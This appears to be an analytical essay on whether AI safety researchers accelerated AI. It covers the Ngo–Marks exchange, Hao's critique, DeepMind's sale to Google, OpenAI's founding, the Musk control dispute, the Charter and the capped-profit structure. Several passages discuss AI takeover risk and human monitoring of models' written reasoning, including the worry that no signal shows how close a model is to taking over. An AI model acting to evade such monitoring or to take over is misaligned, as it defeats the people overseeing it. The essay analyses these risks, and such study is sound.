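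Ngo also suggested that the community should treat appeals to very uncertain counterfactuals as rationalisation, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. A critic replied that this would rule out too many good plans. The critic seems right, because most plans in a competitive field depend on guesses about what others will do. Asking people to write down their reasons in advance would not rule out those plans.

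### The participation account

Christiano answered Hoffman in 2017, while working at OpenAI. He agreed that coordination is generally harder among more groups, and that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment. But he thought a well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to improve cooperation as to damage it. He suspected the real disagreement was whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well.

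Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a fuller defence in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), which Altman reviewed in draft. Hilton thought OpenAI's leaders and their critics disagreed largely about facts. The leaders expected AI to improve more gradually, worried more about bad actors building AGI, and were more hopeful about solving alignment, especially through experiments that need capable models. On those assumptions, it makes sense to build models, release them and learn from what goes wrong. Hilton thought OpenAI released its models partly for that reason and partly for revenue. He expected the leaders to change their minds if the evidence was clear enough.

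Hilton's defence was limited. He thought OpenAI should do more alignment research, and if he had to choose between speeding up and slowing down its capabilities work, he leaned towards slowing it down. He estimated that 100 of its researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Alignment researchers were therefore about a fifth of the total, too few to explain everything OpenAI built or to restrain it much, so the estimate doesn't fully support either side.

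In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying he no longer held many of these opinions. He also warned that OpenAI and its leaders tend to make misleading statements "designed to obscure the truth". This badly weakens his prediction that the leaders would follow the evidence. It does less to weaken the broader idea that researchers can learn about safety by working with capable models.

Marks made the best recent case for that idea in a long reply to Ngo. He leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. He began with the argument that could make him change careers: he makes the same kind of choices as Christiano, those choices made things worse, so he should choose differently. He accepted the comparison with Christiano and said he would not argue that this time was different, which left the question of whether the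 earlier work had made things worse.

Marks granted that alignment research had attracted investment by making AI more commercially valuable. But he thought this was inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Showing that alignment work sped up AI is therefore not enough to show that it was a mistake.

A reader who posts as Raemon drew the opposite conclusion. If companies have to fix such faults to sell their products, Raemon argued, they will do it without help from people worried about extinction, who would do better to work on problems that are harder to see and have no commercial payoff. Someone else replied that a fault may be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough to make the world pause until it is solved. The reply is fair, but Raemon's argument still reduces the credit that safety researchers can claim for work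 their employers wanted anyway.

Marks and Ngo also disagreed about how science works. Ngo had complained that researchers described RLHF as a first step towards better methods of oversight, but hardly ever took the next step. Marks thinks they were right to start there. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. If debate seems to work, researchers who haven't first studied plain human feedback can't tell whether the debating helped or only the human judgements did. Ngo answered that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that he would rather see researchers pursue whatever puzzles them, as Darwin did with birds and beetles. Marks's argument is stronger, because an experiment without a baseline is hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that anyone had to turn the baseline into a product.

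Marks also thinks people forget how much worse today's models could be. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for fuzzy tasks, such as investigating another model's behaviour, when they might have been good only at tasks a computer can score. He suspects much of this comes from building AI out of language models, which is one of the things Ngo blames safety researchers for speeding up.

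### How the exchange ended

Marks asked for a more careful account of what the earlier work had achieved. Ngo replied that this would mean evaluating "the kinds of counterfactuals that I don't think we can reliably evaluate". He agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. Marks accepted that luck should be distinguished from achievement, though neither of them had a way to measure how much of the outcome was due to luck.

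They also disagreed about what to do next. Marks hopes that each generation of AI will help people make the next one safe. For that to work, each generation must not take over, and must be capable and trustworthy enough to help ensure that the next one meets the same conditions. If the plan has any chance of working, even small improvements to today's models are valuable. Ngo objected that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a model is to taking over, so a company could keep believing in the plan until it failed.

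Ngo compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each government had a fairly reasonable case for arming itself and the result was a catastrophe. Marks thought this fitted people who want their own company to win, and said he wasn't mainly one of them. He suggested that some people are more like medics, or like engineers who work on weapons targeting hoping to spare civilians, knowing it will also make their army more effective. He tested his motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his research. But he admitted he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable.

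Ngo liked the story about the engineers and extended it. In his version, a movement in 1905 sees the war coming and wants to prevent it. Governments respond to its warnings about modern weapons by opening new research departments. Some of the movement's leaders go to work there on targeting, and their weapons are so precise that they set off a wave of investment. New members follow them, arguing that each improvement makes weapons safer for civilians. Ngo wrote that by then the movement is dead, because it can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are rationalising or lying.

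Marks took this to mean that he should publicly dissociate himself from the "AI safety" label, so that companies couldn't use his reputation to recruit people for harmful work. He saw the sense in it but declined, because he prefers to write in public about technical matters he knows well and to stay out of disputes between groups. He did concede that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and that safety-minded employees have little political leverage inside the companies and will have less as AI does more of the research. The second concession undercuts one of the main reasons people have given for joining. Ngo said he cared less about labels than about whether people were using a kind of reasoning that is easily corrupted.

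The two agreed to continue in person. Marks had conceded a good deal about the companies, while Ngo had not shown that Marks's own research does harm. But Ngo doubted that anyone can judge what AI would be like without the safety researchers. If he is right, neither he nor Marks can know whether those researchers made it better or worse.

### Hao on inevitability

Ngo and Marks both take the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously. Hao is more sceptical, and calls rogue AI "theoretical". She describes two camps around OpenAI. The Doomers wanted to slow AI down or keep it under tight control, while the Boomers wanted to build it as fast as possible. She thinks they had more in common than they realised, because both spoke of AGI as increasingly inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control it themselves.

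If someone is bound to build AGI, refusing to build it achieves little and building it first looks prudent. In a passage of *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes, Amodei tells Hao that nobody knows what AGI will look like, so OpenAI looks for systems that present some of the same difficulties and hopes to learn from them. Hao comments that this made sense only if one assumed AGI was inevitable, and that OpenAI kept using versions of the argument for years. She calls what OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable" and argues that the race to build enormous models could only have started there, because only OpenAI had billionaire backing, an unusual ideology, and Altman's drive and talent for raising money.

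Hao reports that many of the Doomers blamed Altman for taking their work and using it against their values. Ngo thinks safety researchers themselves caused much of this. Hao's own argument also makes them partly responsible, because they helped spread the assumption that made building ever larger models look reasonable.

Ngo objects that Hao underrates Moore's law, the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. A training run that only a rich laboratory could afford in 2020 would soon have been affordable for many others, and one of them would probably have built a large language model. This is a good answer to the claim that only OpenAI could have done it, but a much weaker answer to the more modest claim that OpenAI made it happen earlier and at far greater expense, and that a belief in inevitability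 helped its staff to justify this.

The objection also weakens the backfire account, because the more likely it is that someone else would have built language models, the less the safety researchers can have sped things up. One of Ngo's readers put the acceleration at two to four years at most, without explaining the estimate. A figure like that doesn't undermine Ngo's main complaint, which is about trust, but the claim that safety researchers did enormous harm depends on the acceleration being fairly large.

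### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Other laboratories' plans and budgets from around 2019 and 2020 would show how close they were to building large language models. If they were close, Hao's stronger claim is wrong and the possible harm in the backfire account is smaller. It would also matter whether those laboratories were acting independently or because OpenAI had gone first and its former safety staff had brought them the idea.

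Marks's case depends on why current models mostly behave well. If models from companies with few safety-minded researchers behave about as well as those from other companies, the main reason is probably commercial pressure or luck. If they behave much worse, the safety researchers probably made a difference. The comparison would be imperfect because companies copy one another's methods.

Sincerity is harder to establish, but dated records could show whether people gave the same reasons in private as in public, and whether anyone dropped a profitable project because its safety rationale had failed. Ngo points out that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier. That fits his account, but it could also mean that the employees honestly came to agree with the decision.

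Another question is whether safety-minded people changed any important decisions from the inside. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* argues that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was so obviously bad in advance that it should count against everyone involved in making it. A critic replied that people who supported the board's dismissal of Altman shouldn't assume the grant's effect on OpenAI's governance was worthless, since the grant came with a board seat. Board minutes and release records could show whether that seat, or any of the jobs safety-minded researchers took, changed what a company built or when it released it.

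## Did founding OpenAI restrain the race or start it?

Any estimate of how far safety-minded people sped up AI depends on what Google would have done without OpenAI. In 2015, OpenAI's founders feared that Google would reach AGI first, largely because it owned DeepMind.

### DeepMind and its sale to Google

DeepMind's founders also worried about what they hoped to build. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI the century's number one risk. He guessed that the chance of humans dying out within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Hassabis believed that people could build AGI and should do it safely and deliberately, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026).

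According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Legg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all belonged to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party after the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Thiel invested in DeepMind within weeks. He paid $2.3 million for nearly half the company, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay by someone at a Chinese AI laboratory who had read a biography of Hassabis and watched a documentary about him.

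Hardly anyone was funding AI companies in 2010, so the introduction mattered more than it would have a few years later. Yudkowsky had by then spent years warning about unsafe AI. The introduction is in some ways a better example for the backfire account than OpenAI, because one identifiable favour led to a laboratory's first substantial funding. Hassabis might still have found another backer or paid for more of the early work himself, since he had made several million pounds from a games company.

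Hassabis met Musk through Thiel, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind. Musk wanted AI to be in responsible hands, according to the Huxiu essay, and Hassabis had described DeepMind as a Manhattan Project with himself as its Oppenheimer. In 2013 DeepMind raised another $25 million, more than half of it from Solina Chau, investing for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Hassabis was tired of proving DeepMind's worth to one investor after another, and he preferred Google because it took AI more seriously than the other big technology companies. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million and offered it computing power, a good deal of independence and an ethics board. The sale also gave DeepMind a parent company that "prints cash", as Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) puts it, while OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling for money.

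The sale alarmed Musk, who had made a bid of his own. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes Musk as still bitter a year later and as calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called Evil Genius that Hassabis had once worked on. Mallaby wrote with Hassabis's help, so this is probably close to how Hassabis's side remembers it. Musk's private emails from 2016 show that he was also frightened of DeepMind, so wounded pride wasn't his only motive.

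### From Altman's email to the launch

Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Altman had been talking to Thiel about DeepMind's progress. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit to hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

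In this argument, Altman was concerned with who would win the race, not with slowing AI down. He offered no evidence for the belief in inevitability that Hao criticises.

Altman sent a fuller plan in June. Seven to ten people would work in a spare building in Mountain View to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be a "first-class requirement". Researchers would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

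Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation. He suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to support it then, and offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk agreed to the whole plan, and his lawyers later used the exchange against Altman, as The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* recounts. In May, a month before he suggested delaying the letter, Altman had promised to "aggressively support all regulation".

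Brockman did much of the recruiting. According to Justen, he had organised a LessWrong reading group while at Stripe. By November 2015 he was sending offers of $175,000 a year, plus 0.25% of each group of start-ups that joined Y Combinator. He told Musk he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was also the best way to become a leading research institution.

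Sutskever was harder to get. He had joined Google after it bought a tiny company that he, Geoffrey Hinton and another of Hinton's students auctioned in 2012. Google won with $44 million after DeepMind had offered about $10 million, according to Huxiu, and Hassabis later tried to hire Sutskever without success. On the day of the launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Shortly before the announcement, Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word.

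Musk told Brockman on 22 November that the launch announcement had to name "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He suggested a funding commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The announcement of 11 December put the commitments at $1 billion, though it said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Donors ended up giving only a fraction of the $1 billion. Thiel was among the funders, so he had now backed both laboratories.

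Musk evidently based the figure on what competitors were spending and on how it would look to the public and possible recruits. That evening he told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side. The founders were already talking like competitors, though they may have hoped to make AI development less of a contest.

### One holder or many

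OpenAI's founders believed that AI would be safer in many hands than in one company's. Brockman explained in his March 2016 reply to Wired's fact checker that if there are many agents with "about the same capabilities", they can keep any one bad actor in check. In April Musk wrote, in response to a question from the New York Times, that they had created OpenAI because power over AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

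This is a reasonable argument against letting a dictator or a monopolist control AI. But it works only if the AIs stay roughly equal and do what their owners want. They must also be about as useful for defence as for attack, which isn't true of every powerful technology.

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected that owners might not be able to control their AIs at all. He worried about a hard takeoff, a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. A careful team would need time to make its system safe before switching it on, and a lead over its competitors would give it that time. If it had published everything, it would have no lead, and whoever took the fewest precautions would switch on their system first. Alexander accepted that openness would be a good policy if AI improved slowly and was easy to control.

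Suppose, for illustration, that each group with a very powerful AI has a 5% chance of losing control of it, and that a single loss is enough for a catastrophe. With one group the risk is 5%. With ten independent groups it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, unless the other groups can contain the uncontrolled AI. Brockman's argument depends on their usually being able to do so, whereas Alexander's view is that they might not have time to try.

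Sutskever largely conceded the objection in his January 2016 email about becoming less open over time. That plan would deal with the danger of handing a nearly finished AGI to someone careless, but not with the effect of early openness on how fast the whole field moved.

The plan also undermined the case for having many holders. If OpenAI stopped sharing its science near the end, it would be one of very few holders, or the only one, just when domination became possible. Everyone else would have to trust its promise to share the benefits. In one answer to Wired, Brockman says that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology, and in the next he hopes for many agents of similar strength. In their published emails from early 2016, none of the founders tries to reconcile the two ideas.

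Sutskever had moved further by July 2017. In an email that OpenAI published in 2024, he told Musk and Brockman that the laboratory should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that exclusive access to Cerebras's chips, if they worked, would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He may have wanted the lead so that OpenAI could afford to be careful. That would fit Alexander's argument, but one laboratory with an overwhelming lead is the opposite of a world in which many equal AIs keep one another in check. Hassabis might have made a similar case for DeepMind.

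### Open Philanthropy's grant

Open Philanthropy was slow to take up AI. Karnofsky published a severe critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and AI risk became an official priority only in 2016, according to Justen, whose employer gets money from Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took the board seat that came with the grant. The grant was equal to more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020.

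The funder said openly that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, especially the chance to influence the laboratory's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the money itself. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers. These ties gave him unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder for him to judge the laboratory impartially.

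On this reasoning, it hardly mattered whether founding OpenAI had been wise, because the laboratory already existed and somebody careful should have a say in it. Altman had reasoned about AGI in much the same way in 2015, when he assumed it would be built and asked only who should build it. Each decision may have been sensible given the one before, but people who reason this way never have to consider whether there should be fewer laboratories.

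OpenAI's benefits from the bargain were also more certain than Open Philanthropy's. OpenAI could count on the money and a respected funder's approval, which probably reassured some recruits who were worried about AI. Open Philanthropy's influence depended on whether the other directors listened to Karnofsky.

### What changed at Google and DeepMind

DeepMind's first known reaction to OpenAI was immediate, if Altman's information was right. On the morning of the launch, he told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day "to try to kill it", and that its people had been "literally cornering" researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. This is hearsay from a competitor, and the emails don't show how many offers DeepMind made. They do show that OpenAI responded the day after the launch by raising each founding researcher's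 pay by $100,000 and asking each for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

So OpenAI probably made DeepMind compete harder for some researchers. But companies were bidding for researchers well before December 2015. Google had won the auction for Hinton's company three years earlier and had since bought DeepMind. In February 2016 Brockman listed what his candidates could earn elsewhere. Facebook was paying one of them $800,000 a year, and Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher at Google Brain, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock, both more than OpenAI was offering.

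The hardware figures support a similar conclusion. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He was asking for money at the time, so he had some reason to make the gap look large. Even if his estimate for Google was five times too high, it is hard to believe that Google had bought so many chips mainly because of OpenAI.

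OpenAI's effect on Microsoft is easier to see. Within a year of being founded as a counterweight to another technology giant, OpenAI was helping Microsoft catch up. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of compute for $10 million and get OpenAI's advice on its cloud service. The stated purpose, in the term sheet's heading, was to "accelerate the development of deep learning" on Microsoft's systems.

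The best evidence that OpenAI changed Google's behaviour comes from much later. When ChatGPT became a sensation, Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard," according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). Google was furious at being surprised, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. It rushed out a chatbot, Bard, and its market value fell by more than $100 billion after a botched debut. It then merged Google Brain with DeepMind, although their main offices were eight time zones apart. Google has since put pressure on OpenAI too. Its Gemini model forced OpenAI into a "code red", according to Axios.

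Before ChatGPT, AI companies seem to have been fairly cautious about releasing new models. *Book review* recounts that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT's release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. If so, a misunderstanding between two companies whose founders feared a race set off its most frantic stage. The reviewer thinks this may have damaged cooperation more than Musk's earlier break with DeepMind.

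Still, founding OpenAI made ChatGPT's release possible but not inevitable. The release came seven years later, and OpenAI could have stayed small or kept the chatbot private.

There is little sign that OpenAI restrained the race, and it is hard to name a project that Google or DeepMind slowed or dropped because OpenAI existed. The founders can fairly point out that no single company controls AI in 2026, as they said they wanted. But Facebook was already investing heavily in AI in 2015, and in 2017 Google's own researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, for anyone to use. Even without OpenAI, Google might never have controlled AI alone. On balance, OpenAI joined a race that had already begun, had a modest effect on it for several years, and then made it much faster by releasing ChatGPT.

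### Musk's view in 2026

Musk has been consistent about why he helped to start OpenAI, but his regret about it has changed. In a February 2023 post quoted by Fortune (2023), he said that it was meant "to serve as a counterweight to Google" and complained that Microsoft effectively controlled it. In July 2026 he told The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that Google had "more or less a monopoly on AI" when he created OpenAI, that Anthropic had then split off from it and was now the leader, and that "my actions have really accelerated AI". He said that he hadn't intended this.

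Musk rarely admits to a mistake on this scale, which is some reason to take the remark seriously. But the remark also gives him a very large part in the history of AI. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration", so he might as well join in. He owns an AI company, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observes that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

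His two claims are also hard to reconcile. If every path leads to acceleration, founding OpenAI made little difference to the speed and he has little to regret, whereas a large difference would mean that at least one path was slower. Altman had assumed in 2015 that nobody could stop AI. By 2026 Musk was treating the pace of AI as proof of this, though part of that pace came from people who had acted on the assumption.

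Musk still sees competitors as a safeguard. In the same interview he proposed that leading companies should have a week or two to test one another's new models before release, because "competitors can keep each other honest". This adds inspection to the 2015 argument that AI should be in many hands. It improves the argument, since other companies would have a chance to find a fault before anyone is exposed to it. Musk could have started cooperating sooner, because several of the companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that xAI isn't a member.

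Musk knows why he gave the money, but he has no special knowledge of what Google would have done without OpenAI. Google's internal documents would be much better evidence, but Google wasn't a party to his lawsuit, so the case exposed OpenAI's early plans and left Google's mostly private. The most useful documents would be Google's and DeepMind's hiring plans and chip orders from just before and after OpenAI's founding on 11 December 2015. If the later versions are much the same, the founding had little early effect on either company. If managers asked for more money or earlier results because of OpenAI, Musk is right about acceleration, and it began long before ChatGPT. Google's release plans for its own chatbots in 2021 and 2022 would show how long it would have waited if OpenAI hadn't gone first.

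## Could a charity have paid for frontier models?

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders doubted that a charity could keep up with Google. Over the next two years they argued about who should control a for-profit company, lost their biggest donor, created a company that capped investors' returns and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI says that the cost of compute left it little choice. How true that is depends on which year's costs are considered and on what OpenAI was trying to build.

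### The estimate of compute needs

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and even a simplified one-on-one version took more than a thousand processor cores per experiment. Researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, so a competitive cluster now had to be 10 to 100 times bigger than before.

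In an update reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He asked for ten times as many graphics processors within two months. Musk replied that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

In July, Sutskever estimated that going from 600 processors to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the following year. He thought spending would then have to grow exponentially, but that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI. Donors could have covered the $12 million, since Musk alone was giving $5 million a quarter. But $10 billion was about 75 times what all donors gave OpenAI between 2016 and 2020.

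The larger figure was a guess, and in the same email Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. But he was right that costs would rise sharply, and if anything he guessed too low. Microsoft alone later put $13 billion into OpenAI.

### Who would control the company

On 13 July Brockman reported to Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The conversation had begun with the idea of merging with the chipmaker Cerebras. Eight days later Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit in 2018 that made hardware as well as doing research, and turn into a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading human players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk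 wrote that night, "This is the triggering event."

The founders therefore agreed on a for-profit, then spent about six weeks arguing over shares and control. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90% of the equity and later for less, but "it always was a majority", CTV News reported. The emails don't confirm the 90% figure, though messages between Brockman and Zilis from early September mention 50% to 60%. OpenAI says Musk told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

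On 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have a seat each. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people as new investors joined. On a board of 16, he would have a quarter of the votes. At the trial he told jurors that he had also meant his majority shareholding to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

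Altman remembered it differently. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he recalls that Musk refused to sign anything limiting how long he would have control. When the others asked what would happen if Musk died, he said something about perhaps passing control to his children.

Musk's email fits his account of what he intended, but it also shows why the others wanted a contract. Under his rules, a new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. With four directors of his own, Musk could have kept the board at seven and kept his majority indefinitely.

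Brockman and Sutskever were at first willing to give Musk nearly full control for two or three years. In late August they told Zilis he could have it if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would end up with absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

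On 20 September, just before committing themselves, they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could create one. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

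They also admitted that they hadn't pressed the question of control earlier because they had been thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years. Brockman's private notes from that month include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", which Fortune (2026) quotes from a court order. The objection still looks sincere to me, because raising it put both their shares and OpenAI's main source of money at risk.

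Musk ended the talks within minutes. He testified that his co-founders had gone back on an agreement and really wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. Brockman remembered Musk storming out of a meeting after the co-founders refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he told the jury, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

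### What Musk was told that autumn

Within two days, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all said they would continue with the nonprofit. Musk testified that he believed such reassurances and went on to donate more than $10 million, as reported in The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. Altman testified that Musk stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million. According to an AP report carried by PBS News, Musk gave roughly $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

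Rent probably explains most of the difference. Musk paid about $3 million a year for OpenAI's offices until 2020, which would come to between $7 million and $10 million after the talks collapsed. If so, he kept supporting OpenAI, but he had stopped giving the money it used for research and salaries.

The witnesses also disagreed about whether anyone had made Musk a promise. Brockman testified that he never committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). Altman also denied that the founders had promised never to pursue a for-profit. But Fortune describes a November 2017 meeting at which the two men assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

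Brockman's notes from 6 November are awkward for both sides. Musk's lawyers quoted short passages, and OpenAI published longer ones in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI says that Musk was demanding two more board seats and a promise not to quit, and that they never accepted. But Brockman also predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He seems to have avoided an explicit promise while knowing that Musk might believe he had one.

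In the notes, Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at $150 million at most and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He and Sutskever ranked a benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to start something else third. A well-funded charity was therefore acceptable to them as late as November 2017.

Musk thought they would never find the funding. He complained that Bill Gates hadn't even visited the office, and that he himself was providing 70% of the cash when he had expected to be one donor among several. He said anyone who heard the figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills". Still, he encouraged them to try, and offered to give up his title if it would help to attract someone.

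### Tesla and Musk's departure

In January 2018 they considered raising the $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. According to OpenAI, Musk supported the idea at first. Altman warned him on 21 January that members of the safety team had serious concerns, and ten days later Musk rejected it as a threat to everyone's credibility.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, suggested another solution, which was to attach OpenAI to Tesla. He estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at about $250 million before compute, and thought they might since have doubled. He said OpenAI was "burning cash" and couldn't match that. He thought a for-profit would bring in investment, but building a product would distract the researchers and investors might push them in the wrong direction. Under his plan, OpenAI's researchers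 would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, and the extra car sales would pay for AI research.

Musk called this "exactly right". OpenAI says the offer came with an immediate $1 billion budget, but that its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Sutskever had already objected that Tesla's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. The plan also depended on a self-driving schedule that Tesla later missed.

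Musk left the board in February. Fortune (2019) reported that the public explanation was a conflict of interest, since Tesla was doing more of its own AI work. The conflict was real, but he had also lost the arguments about control and about Tesla, and he thought OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI says he told staff at a farewell meeting to go after the billions if they could find them.

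Altman testified that Musk giving OpenAI a 0% chance of success was "burned into" his memory. In the surviving email, from December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He was also demanding that OpenAI get more money, which it soon did.

### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of how it would pursue its mission. Altman had sent Musk a draft the week before, and Musk replied "Sounds fine". OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to cooperate with other institutions. It also said it expected to publish less of its research over time because of safety and security concerns.

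OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did, and to start assisting that project instead. It said it was worried that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. The two sides would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

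The promise is attractive because two careful laboratories racing each other can end up with a less safe result than either wanted. But OpenAI itself would have judged whether a competitor shared its values and took enough care. It would also have needed to know how close the competitor was, which companies try to keep secret. If OpenAI wanted to keep competing, it could always have concluded that one of the conditions wasn't met. By April 2026 the promise was no longer in the company's statement of its principles, according to Euronews (2026).

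OpenAI also said in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society, because policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough. It expected to need "substantial resources". Eleven months before announcing the new company, OpenAI had committed itself to the most expensive way of pursuing its mission, which largely ruled out remaining a charity of modest size.

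### How the capped-profit company worked

After dropping the coin offering, Altman looked for investors who would accept a limited return. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing for a return capped at 50 times what they put in, and seemed willing "just for access reasons". A year later Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the finished structure and a first round led by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Vinod Khosla.

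The published version (OpenAI, 2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if their share of the proceeds came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI also capped employees' returns. Later investors would negotiate their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower as the risk fell.

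The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees had to sign a statement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules were strong as written, but they depended on directors being willing to cost their colleagues a great deal of money. Hoffman was on the board, and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors.

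TechCrunch reported worries at the time that the new company might turn out no different from other AI start-ups. The concern was reasonable, since returns were capped at 100 times the investment and few investments ever earn that much. But the cap could still matter if AGI produced far more wealth than any start-up ever had, as the founders expected.

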